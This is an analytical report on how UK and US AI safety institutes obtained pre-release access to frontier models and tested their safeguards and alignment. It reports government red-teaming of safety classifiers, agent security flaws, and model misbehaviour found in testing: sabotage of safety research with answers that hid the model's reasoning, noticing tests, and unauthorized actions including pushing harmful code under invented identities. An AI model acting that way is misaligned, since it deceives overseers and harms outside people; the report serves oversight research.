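| Parties | Date | Public wording on access | Stage named | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | "continue their research collaboration" | None | Not legally binding |
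| UK and OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Possible "technical information sharing programme" | None | Not legally binding |
| UK and Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | "priority technical access to its frontier models" | None | Not legally binding |
| UK AISI and Google DeepMind (research; unpublished) | Announced 11 December 2025 | "proprietary models, data and ideas" (company); "data and ideas" (institute) | None | Not stated |
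| UK AISI and Microsoft (unpublished) | Announced May 2026 | Work to test frontier models; no access terms | None | Not stated |
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI (unpublished) | Announced 29 August 2024 | Access "prior to and following their public release" | Before release | Memoranda of understanding, normally unenforceable |
| US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (unpublished) | Announced 5 May 2026 | Evaluation "before they are publicly available" | Before release | Voluntary; terms not public |

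Only the American wording refers to a stage of a model's life cycle, which is public release, so on paper the US institute has the better promise on timing. The comparison is a little unfair to the British side, because NIST was announcing agreements about testing, while DSIT was writing broad partnerships that covered testing in a sentence or a section. Anything UK AISI and the developers have settled about handing over models is probably in separate documents or in working practice. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, refers to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

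UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 partnership between the two institutes that covers sharing access to models. A checkpoint that a developer gave to one institute could therefore reach the other, which could in theory make up for gaps in each institute's own agreements. The developer would presumably have to consent, since it owns the model and might have provided it on condition that it went no further. In September 2026 the US government showed that it could also obstruct such sharing.

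### Washington's request to hold back models

De Zoete's letter concerned Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand. ITPro reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, although similar US bodies had received the model. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that no organization outside the US had access and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

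Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story of 24 September carried by CNA. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore fairly well established, although neither company confirmed it.

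It is less certain how long the practice had been in place. The senior US official told Politico, as quoted by ITPro, that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's long record of pre-release tests, unless US reviewers had usually finished in time for the British to start. The institute's test of Astra could fit that explanation. Alternatively, the official may have been presenting a new policy as an old one.

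A US review that must finish first leaves UK AISI less time to test a model before release. If a developer gives the US a model four weeks before release and the review takes two, UK AISI has at most two weeks left, and the developer is more likely to have finished training by the time the British tests start. The request didn't breach any of the published British memoranda. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contain no promise of access, and a promise would not have been legally binding.

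The UK regained access within weeks. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, described this as reversing a US policy that had required White House approval first and, citing The Telegraph, credited lobbying by Narayan.

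The accounts don't agree on how much access the UK had lost. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the US, while the earlier reports mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Argon, the one model that Narayan named, is weak evidence of early access because Google had announced it 12 days before the speech. 9to5Google reported the 30 September announcement at the time.

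When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident testing would continue. Neither government appears to have published the terms, so it isn't clear whether a US review still comes first for some models.

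## When the institutes actually received models

Neither institute appears to have published the exact day it first received a developer's model. Their joint reports from 2024 mention "a limited period of access" before release, and the companies' accounts name a month at best. Most lead times are therefore unknown, and the others are upper limits. The versions the institutes tested provide better evidence about training. OpenAI very probably trained o1 further after saving the copy that the institutes received. No public case shows that a developer was still training a model while an institute had access to it.

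| Model (tester) | First access | Release | Lead time in days | Version tested | Grade of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (UK) | Unknown | 20 June 2024 | Unknown | "Near-final model" | Snapshot or release candidate |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US and UK) | Unknown | 22 October 2024 | Unknown; probably at most 54 for the US | "Pre-deployment version" | Unknown |
| o1 (US and UK) | Unknown | 5 December 2024 | Unknown; probably at most 98 for the US | "Early version" with formatting faults | Probably snapshot |
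| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (US and UK) | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | Models with successive versions of their safeguards | Unknown |
| ChatGPT agent (UK) | May 2025 or later | July 2025 | At most 91 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (UK) | May 2025 or later | August 2025 | At most 122 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (UK) | Unknown | November 2025 | Unknown | "Pre-release snapshot" | Snapshot or release candidate |
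| Claude Mythos Preview (UK) | Unknown | April 2026, to selected partners | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (UK) | By 13 May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | "Newer" checkpoint | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (UK) | Not before release | 1 September 2026, to selected partners | None | None before release | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (UK) | Before release; date unknown | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Pre-release version | Unknown |
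| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (UK) | Reportedly not before release | 22 September 2026 | None | None before release | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (UK) | Unknown | 17 November 2026 | Unknown | Version with cyber safeguards disabled | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (SecureBio, a non-government tester) | 26 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 22 | One checkpoint with several safeguard settings | Probably release candidate |

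### The tests of 2024

In June 2024, UK AISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic's model card called "a near-final model", as quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The phrase suggests that Anthropic changed something before release, but this could have been a last round of post-training or only new instructions. The post guesses that the institute had very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper.

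That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how they used their limited time. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and sent Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

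The report gives no starting date for this work, but the date of the US agreement with Anthropic puts a rough limit on the lead time. NIST announced the agreement on 29 August 2024, 54 days before the release on 22 October. If the US institute received nothing before it signed, it had the model for at most 54 days before release, and probably much less, since Anthropic is unlikely to have had the model ready on the day of signing. By the same reasoning, the limit for o1 is 98 days. The agreement dates set no limit for UK AISI, which was already testing models.

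The joint report gives the release date as 22 October in its introduction but 10 October in a later passage. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* supports 22 October, as does the date in the model's identifier. A 12-day error would be a large share of any lead time under 54 days.

The test of o1, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, provides more evidence about training. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they received an "early version" that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests twice. They warned that a version better optimized for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

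OpenAI later worked on the same kind of fault. The system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, distinguishes a near-final checkpoint from the version released on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). Between the two, OpenAI did more post-training that made the model better at following formats and instructions. The card describes what the institutes tested only as "a version of the o1 model". Their copy had formatting faults, so it probably dates from before the training that reduced them, which makes this snapshot access. OpenAI may have done that training while the institutes were still testing or after seeing their findings.

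OpenAI ran its own dangerous-capability tests on the near-final checkpoint and judged that the results still applied to the released model because the pretrained base had not changed. It did much the same a little later, according to its *o3-mini System Card*. This is reasonable when the changes are small, but the institutes had warned that fixing the faults they saw in o1 might raise its scores, so their results may understate what the released model could do.

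OpenAI also let outsiders test models in 2024 before it had finished training them. In an account of its work with external experts on the o1 series, OpenAI wrote that testers had snapshots "at different stages of training and mitigation maturity" from early August to mid-September. This is closer to mid-training access than any access either institute has reported. The passage doesn't name the testers, so the institutes may or may not have been among them.

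### Anthropic's "various stages of model development"

Anthropic made the broadest public claim about when the institutes had access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes a partnership in which both institutes had access to Anthropic's systems "at various stages of model development".

On the strongest reading, the phrase means that Anthropic shared checkpoints from training runs still under way. It could also mean that the institutes received snapshots from post-training, as they probably did with o1. Or "systems" could include the filters around a model as well as the model itself, in which case "various stages" might only mean before and after each product's launch.

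Anthropic's examples best fit the weakest of these readings. They concern Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations with Claude and block attempts to get around its safeguards. The institutes evaluated several versions of these classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued testing afterwards. A company can keep improving a classifier for months after it finishes training the model the classifier protects.

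Anthropic wrote in the post that testers could first develop attacks against "base models", which most likely means models without safeguards, since the preceding sentence describes a range from unprotected models to fully protected ones. AI researchers often use the term for a model fresh from pretraining, and if Anthropic meant that, the institutes had very early access.

Dated cases give the middle reading some support. UK AISI tested the near-final Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year before the statement and reported on a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 two months after the statement. No dated case supports the strongest reading. Anthropic argued in the post that deeper access improves testing, so it had a reason to mention checkpoints from a live training run if it had shared any. It also had commercial reasons not to mention them, so its silence is only moderate evidence that it shared none.

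Later retellings made the claim sound stronger. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that the cooperation had "reached inside the development process". This is accurate for the safeguards, but a reader could easily take it to mean model training.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as Anthropic's account, UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. Because OpenAI gives only months, the lead time could have been as long as 91 days for ChatGPT agent and 122 days for GPT-5. No direct statement supports a longer lead time, and GPT-5 might well have been in post-training four months before its release.

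However, the May date marks the start of work on safeguards. OpenAI described a continuing collaboration that it did not tie to "an individual launch", and did not say when UK AISI first received GPT-5. In May the institute may have been testing new filters around an older model.

CAISI also received early access to ChatGPT agent. Its staff used the time to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two security flaws. They combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access evidently helped, but CAISI reached its main result after the release.

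### The Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot

In its November 2025 post, UK AISI called only Opus 4.5 a "pre-release snapshot" and referred to the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, just by name. The testers evidently knew that their copy of Opus 4.5 might differ from the released version.

The difference matters for the kind of test the institute ran. According to AI Tech Connect's description of a later paper from the same line of work, the institute placed models in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The study used 270 scenarios and eight real research codebases rewritten to look like Anthropic's internal projects. It compared the Opus 4.5 snapshot with Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

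Post-training strongly affects how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat its employer. Another round could change the result in either direction, but would probably matter less for a test of chemistry knowledge. So if Anthropic did train Opus 4.5 further after saving the snapshot, the released model could have behaved differently in the same scenarios.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

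Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest public case of an institute testing the same model at two points in its development. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited it to selected partners in a cybersecurity project. UK AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

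On 13 May the institute reported on a second copy, which it called a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint". This copy completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

A newer checkpoint should mean that Anthropic had trained the model further, although people also use "checkpoint" loosely for any updated version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* called it only a new Mythos. But a better score on the hardest simulation suggests that the model itself had changed.

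It is harder to say whether either test took place before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports, as an example of earlier cooperation, that the institute had "Claude Mythos 5 when it first launched in April". This probably refers to Mythos Preview, and "when it first launched" could mean on launch day or some time before. By the second test, Anthropic's partners had been using some version of the model for about a month. UK AISI may have received the newer copy before those partners did, but there is no public evidence of that.

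The second test does show how quickly a result can go out of date. An institute that had tested only the first copy would have had no evidence that Mythos could complete Cooling Tower. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder later reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that trend.

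### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute had tested Astra "only last week", which would put the tests within days of the release. The work probably began earlier, because the institute had to finish both evaluations in time for the system card.

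Exactly when UK AISI received its copy matters because OpenAI reportedly paused training for two weeks in August. If the copy arrived before or during the pause, this would be one of the likeliest cases of access before training ended. If it arrived in the last days of August, it was probably the release candidate. Public sources don't show when it arrived.

Publication dates also don't show when an institute received a model, because it can publish weeks after it finishes testing. On 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, UK AISI published a further finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.)

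UK AISI missed Claude Mythos 5.1 and then the next launches too. The White House's reported request to hold models back from British testers covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. According to ITPro, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports on 11 October that Washington had relented. If UK AISI received the three models only then, its access began about 19 days after launch.

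The most recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks later and reports results for a version with its cyber safeguards disabled. A developer can supply such a version before or after a release, so the paper's date and the configuration tested don't show when the institute received it.

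### What a lead time of 22 days shows

The only exact access dates come from a private tester, SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives four dates:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access to the model.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated versions that OpenAI was considering for launch.
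- 13 November: it delivered its final report.

OpenAI released the model on 17 November, after a lead time of 22 days. SecureBio produced its first findings in 4 days, OpenAI took another 7 to supply new versions, and 11 days remained before launch.

Those 22 days could have included a lot of training or none. If OpenAI's last training run had ended on 20 October, SecureBio would have seen only a finished model. If it had ended on 5 November, SecureBio would have had 10 days of access while training continued.

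SecureBio wrote that the variants it assessed had "the same underlying model checkpoint" but differed in their safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI had largely settled the model's weights by 26 October, so SecureBio probably had access to a release candidate despite a lead time of three weeks. UK AISI may have received the model earlier or later than SecureBio.

Developers rarely publish the date of a model's last training run. Often the nearest they come is a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives a cutoff of April 2024 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six months before its release. But Anthropic could have kept training the model on that data until shortly before the release, so the cutoff doesn't show whether the institutes received a finished model.

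The time available also limits what testers can learn. UK AISI's hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours per successful run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute found that a mistake in its network settings had given the models a better starting position than intended. Testers who received a model three days before launch could complete such a run, but they would have little time to find such a mistake and rerun the test.

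Counting from release also misses the time a model spends in internal use. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI's leadership wrote to the prime minister on 30 November 2026 that this period increasingly lasts months for the strongest models, so governments may learn what those models can do only after a long delay. An institute that routinely received checkpoints from every leading developer would have less reason to worry about this. But the warning may have been aimed at developers that share little with UK AISI.

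### Whether test results changed training

An institute's findings can affect a model's training only if the developer receives them while it still plans to train the model further, and then acts on them. The best evidence that the developer acted on them would be a second test by the institute after the extra training. No public case shows all three steps for a frontier model itself.

Government testing did change how OpenAI and Anthropic built the classifiers that serve as safeguards. In OpenAI's account of the 2025 work, UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of them led OpenAI to do "focused training" on its classifiers, and by the end the institute found the system much harder to break. Anthropic reported that after one government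 team found a general method of disguising harmful requests to get past its filters, it redesigned the filters rather than fixing that one weakness. Neither company wrote that the findings had changed the training of GPT-5 or Claude.

UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic probably trained the model in between, but there is no sign that the first results influenced that training. The second version was better at attacking networks, and Anthropic was offering the model to partners for security work, so it may not have wanted to weaken that skill. It did try to reduce the cyber abilities of another model, Claude Opus 4.7. An IT Pro headline described this as happening in the wake of the Mythos release, but did not link the decision to the institute's tests.

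SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external filters turned off. The variant rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI quickly supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. OpenAI may have given the model a short extra round of post-training, or it may have changed only the model's instructions. The second explanation would fit better with SecureBio's remark about a single underlying checkpoint.

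The most serious government finding of 2026 came too late to test in this way. Ticong reported that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs during cyber tests that summer, and attributed 17 of the 19 to Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to a genuine open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer, who turned the code down.

Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, seemed to behave better. In the company's own simulations, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have used what it knew of UK AISI's findings when it trained the new version. But it still hadn't finished reviewing UK AISI's transcripts after the launch, and UK AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. On 23 October, 52 days after that release, UK AISI published its own analysis of why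 Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

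## What the institutes were given to test

Developers have published few dates, but they have been more open about what they handed over. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each listed the model versions, tools and documents they had given to government testers. The testers received much more than ordinary users get, but most of the items concern the safeguards around a model, such as filters and monitoring systems. Neither list includes any record of how the company trained the model.

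An institute could have deep access to a finished model, or shallow access to one still in training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification of the access outside testers can receive. It puts model copies from "various points during training" in the shallowest category of pre-release access, in which a tester can send the model questions and read the answers but can't look inside it. The deepest category gives the tester a full view of the model's internal calculations, which a developer could offer for a model it finished months ago.

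### Seven kinds of access

The table is ordered roughly from shallow to deep access and draws mainly on the 2025 accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic often referred only to "government red-teamers" (testers who act as attackers), so it isn't certain that both institutes received every item the company provided.

| Access | Who received it | What it lets testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a running model | Both institutes, from several developers | What the model does for an ordinary user, including when it refuses |
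| Models with safeguards reduced or removed | UK AISI, from OpenAI; government testers, from Anthropic; CAISI, "frequently", from developers | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Early versions of safeguard systems | UK AISI, from OpenAI; both institutes, from Anthropic | Weaknesses that the developer can still fix before launch |
| Classifier scores | Government testers, from Anthropic | How strongly a filter reacted to a request, as well as whether it blocked it |
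| Reasoning of internal monitoring models | UK AISI, from OpenAI | Why a monitor misjudged a conversation |
| Selected safeguards switched off | UK AISI, from OpenAI | How strong each remaining safeguard is by itself |
| Internal documents | UK AISI, from OpenAI; government testers, from Anthropic | Whether the safeguards do what the company intended |

Testers can't always tell from ordinary queries whether a model is refusing or doesn't know the answer. For example, a tester might ask 100 hard questions on a dangerous subject and get useful answers to 3 from the public version. If a helpful-only version answers 70, the model has the knowledge and its safeguards are blocking the answers. If the helpful-only version also answers 3, the model has little dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to block.

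UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, treats three kinds of access as essential: helpful-only access, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning shows what someone could get a model to do with a little extra training. Neither company's 2025 account mentions fine-tuning, so going by those accounts, the institutes received two of the three.

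A developer can make a helpful-only version of a model already on sale by leaving out the training that teaches it to refuse, so giving testers one is no sign of early access. The same is true of the models with reduced safeguards that, according to NIST, CAISI frequently receives.

Testers also learn more from queries if they can read the model's chain of thought. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had this access for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. They counted how often each model raised the possibility that it was being tested, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. With its reasoning turned on, the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 raised it in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The count for GPT-5 was zero, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning and it wrote little when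 it used tools, so they may have missed any suspicions it had.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, reports a later round of tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, each model took over a task partway through, when the earlier steps were already an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user didn't match its own reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. A tester who saw only the model's answers would have been much less likely to notice the mismatch.

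These alignment tests are the main public example of an institute studying an unreleased model's own behavior in depth. The longer and closer collaborations of 2025 were about safeguards.

### OpenAI's work with the two institutes

OpenAI protects against biological misuse in layers. Its models refuse some requests, separate monitoring models check conversations, and the company bans accounts that break its rules. An outsider who attacks the whole system learns only whether the attack succeeded. From May to August 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI examine the layers separately.

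OpenAI switched off some safeguards and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts, so that the institute could test one component without interference from the others. The testers could read the chain of thought of the monitoring models, which showed why a monitor had let something pass. OpenAI also shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Without it, a tester who got an answer about a laboratory technique couldn't have told whether a safeguard had failed or OpenAI meant to allow the answer.

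During the weekly exchanges, OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's results. The institute's reports led to extra training for OpenAI's classifiers, engineering fixes, and changes in how the company enforced its policies. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed errors in how OpenAI had set it up.

Most of the evidence that the safeguards improved comes from OpenAI, which reported that by the end an attacker would probably have lost their account before finding a general way around them. UK AISI confirmed on its website that it had received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It referred readers to OpenAI's post for the rest, which suggests it had no serious objection to the company's account.

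The number of flaws UK AISI found doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the testers had information and conditions that an attacker would lack. The arrangement was good for finding weaknesses quickly, but it wasn't designed to estimate the danger to the public.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT agent as a product. It found two flaws in the released version that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed that they weren't. It used ChatGPT agent to help search for flaws.

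OpenAI fixed both flaws in one business day. This suggests that they were in the software around the model, because a developer could hardly retrain a frontier model, test it again and replace the public version in a day. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of training would probably not have revealed either one.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic said the institutes tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers as part of its "respective agreements" with them. The US agreement therefore seems to cover safeguards as well as models, which fits NIST's 2024 announcement of joint research on reducing risks.

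The testers could see what each protection contributed by testing configurations that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. They could also see the classifiers' scores and tell whether a decision was narrow, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a request. Anthropic saved them a lot of guesswork by providing documents that described the design of the safeguards, weaknesses it already knew about, and the specific requests its policies prohibited.

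Anthropic described five ways the government teams found to get past the classifiers. It redesigned its filters after one finding, and responded to others by patching some of the weaknesses and improving its detection methods. One team built software that automatically improved its own attacks, and Anthropic was still working through the results when it published its account. The two sides were in touch every day at critical moments. The institutes also advised the company on the evidence it needed to support its claims about risk, and on how to monitor a model and respond quickly after release.

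Both companies chose what to publish, and neither wrote about any requests it turned down. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of what the institutes received, but they can't show whether either institute asked for a checkpoint or training records and was refused.

### What access to safeguards implies about training

Developers can share unfinished safeguards much more easily than unfinished frontier models, because they can replace a classifier without changing the model it protects. An institute can report a weakness one week and attack an improved version the next. Each report also helps the developer fix a problem that might otherwise embarrass it after launch. A worrying report on a half-trained model is less welcome, because the developer might have to change or stop a very expensive training run.

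The 2025 work is evidence that early and repeated access is practical. Government testers handled confidential material for months, and both companies praised the results. Classifiers are trained models, so in a narrow sense the institutes tested successive versions of models that a developer was still improving. A company that wanted to share checkpoints of its main model could build on these working relationships.

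But none of this shows that either institute had access to the training of GPT-5 or Claude. All the collaboration the companies described could have taken place after the main models had finished training. The companies' disclosures about safeguards included items from the most detailed level of Charnock and colleagues' classification, such as internal policies and direct access to classifiers. The companies don't mention sharing even the lowest level of information about training data, which includes a list of the topics the developer left out.

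Testing public safeguards also does little about harm during training. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 did so during a training run, so filters designed for customers' conversations wouldn't have been the relevant barrier.

### What mid-training access would require

To follow a model through training, an institute would need a series of checkpoints, records of the training and its rewards, tests with results it could compare across checkpoints, and a secure place to work. Public sources show that the institutes have had some of these, but not for a training run known to be under way.

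The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of possible safety practices, includes tests at "various pre-specified checkpoints" during pretraining and fine-tuning. The results could inform a decision to pause or adjust the run. The checkpoints are set in advance because a developer that chose them during the run could skip an inconvenient one. In October 2024, UK AISI suggested testing whenever a model in training overtook the best existing models on general benchmarks. It called testing at intervals across the life cycle a "more sophisticated approach" than its own practice, so it probably wasn't doing this routinely at the time.

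UK AISI has since seen more than one version of some models. It tested two copies of Mythos Preview, and Souly and colleagues based some of their scenarios on earlier interactions with "an earlier checkpoint" of the Opus 4.5 snapshot, but didn't give the checkpoint's date or stage of training. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model and only partly checked by hand, UK AISI's testing of Opus 4.5 began on 13 November 2025 and lasted 8 days. If both versions of Opus 4.5 fell within that period, they were only days apart, which would look more like access to two late snapshots than access throughout training.

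Other testers may have come closer to getting a model before training ended. According to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, quoted in the same compilation, outside testers had snapshots from "different stages of training" between early March and late June 2024. OpenAI released the model on 13 May, about ten weeks into that period. The quoted passage doesn't name the institutes among the testers.

A checkpoint can show that a model has begun to look for ways around restrictions, but not what caused the change. To find the cause, testers would need training records showing what data the developer used and, in reinforcement learning, which tasks it set and what the grader rewarded. In the September 2026 incident, OpenAI found that its reward signal already penalized the agent's behavior. A tester without the records might have blamed the grader and recommended the wrong fix.

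The UK government's menu suggests that developers tell the authorities about a model's data, computing power and planned tests before training, and send updates at each evaluation checkpoint. No public statement by the companies or the institutes describes an institute receiving this information. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the 2025 collaborations included access to "training data", but neither company's post mentions it. The article is weak evidence for this claim, which appears nowhere else, because it also wrongly attributes CAISI's initial, mistaken judgment of the ChatGPT agent flaws to OpenAI's engineers.

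Comparable tests are hard to run during training. Testers would have to give each raw pretraining checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before they could compare scores. Later in training, as with the institutes' copy of o1, a newer version might score higher simply because it had learned to use its tools. The test questions would also have to stay secret, and UK AISI has asked developers for guarantees that they won't log its tests. A leak would do more damage during training, because the questions could end up in the model's training data.

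The institutes also have little time for testing. In 2024 UK AISI said its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and its most thorough tests took several weeks. According to the system cards that miclchen quotes, the institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues also noted that the institute had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. An institute on that schedule couldn't complete its most thorough tests once, so it couldn't repeat them at every checkpoint.

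UK AISI has some experience of comparable testing. It ran the same simulated network attack on both copies of Mythos Preview, and it has put snapshots and released models through the same sabotage scenarios. But it changed and expanded the sabotage tests between November 2025 and April 2026, which is sensible for research but makes results harder to compare over time. To compare results during a training run, it would have to keep at least some of the tests fixed.

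An institute would also have to protect the model. Someone who stole a late checkpoint would get much of what the developer had paid for, possibly before the company had trained the model to refuse anything. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk in outside testing, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. The study, which Google supported, covers private testers rather than governments, but a government laboratory would face the same dangers. The UK government's 2023 menu suggests that testers who cannot show adequate security use interfaces that prevent them from copying the model.

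The institutes come closest to meeting this requirement. UK AISI has described using code names for each company and each pre-release test, and restricting the work to named groups of staff. The US agreements support testing in classified environments, although NIST didn't say whether any had taken place. No public source describes either institute running a checkpoint from a training run still in progress, in its own secure facility or on a developer's premises.

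## The 2026 US order on models under development

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary process for examining the most capable AI models before release. The published wording of the US centre's agreements with developers refers only to public release, but the order also allows developers to approach the government about models "under development", which can include models still in training. However, the government's period for examining a model comes later and is counted back from the model's release.

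### Section 3 clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work.

Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, other Department of War officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold.

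The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that tended to evade its developer's control, unless the model was also good at hacking.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* suggests that the benchmark could mark a move away from the computing-power thresholds the government has used before. That would affect how early a model can be identified. A developer can estimate a training run's computing power before starting it, so a computing-power threshold can identify a model on the first day of training. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and a result from halfway through training may not hold for the finished version.

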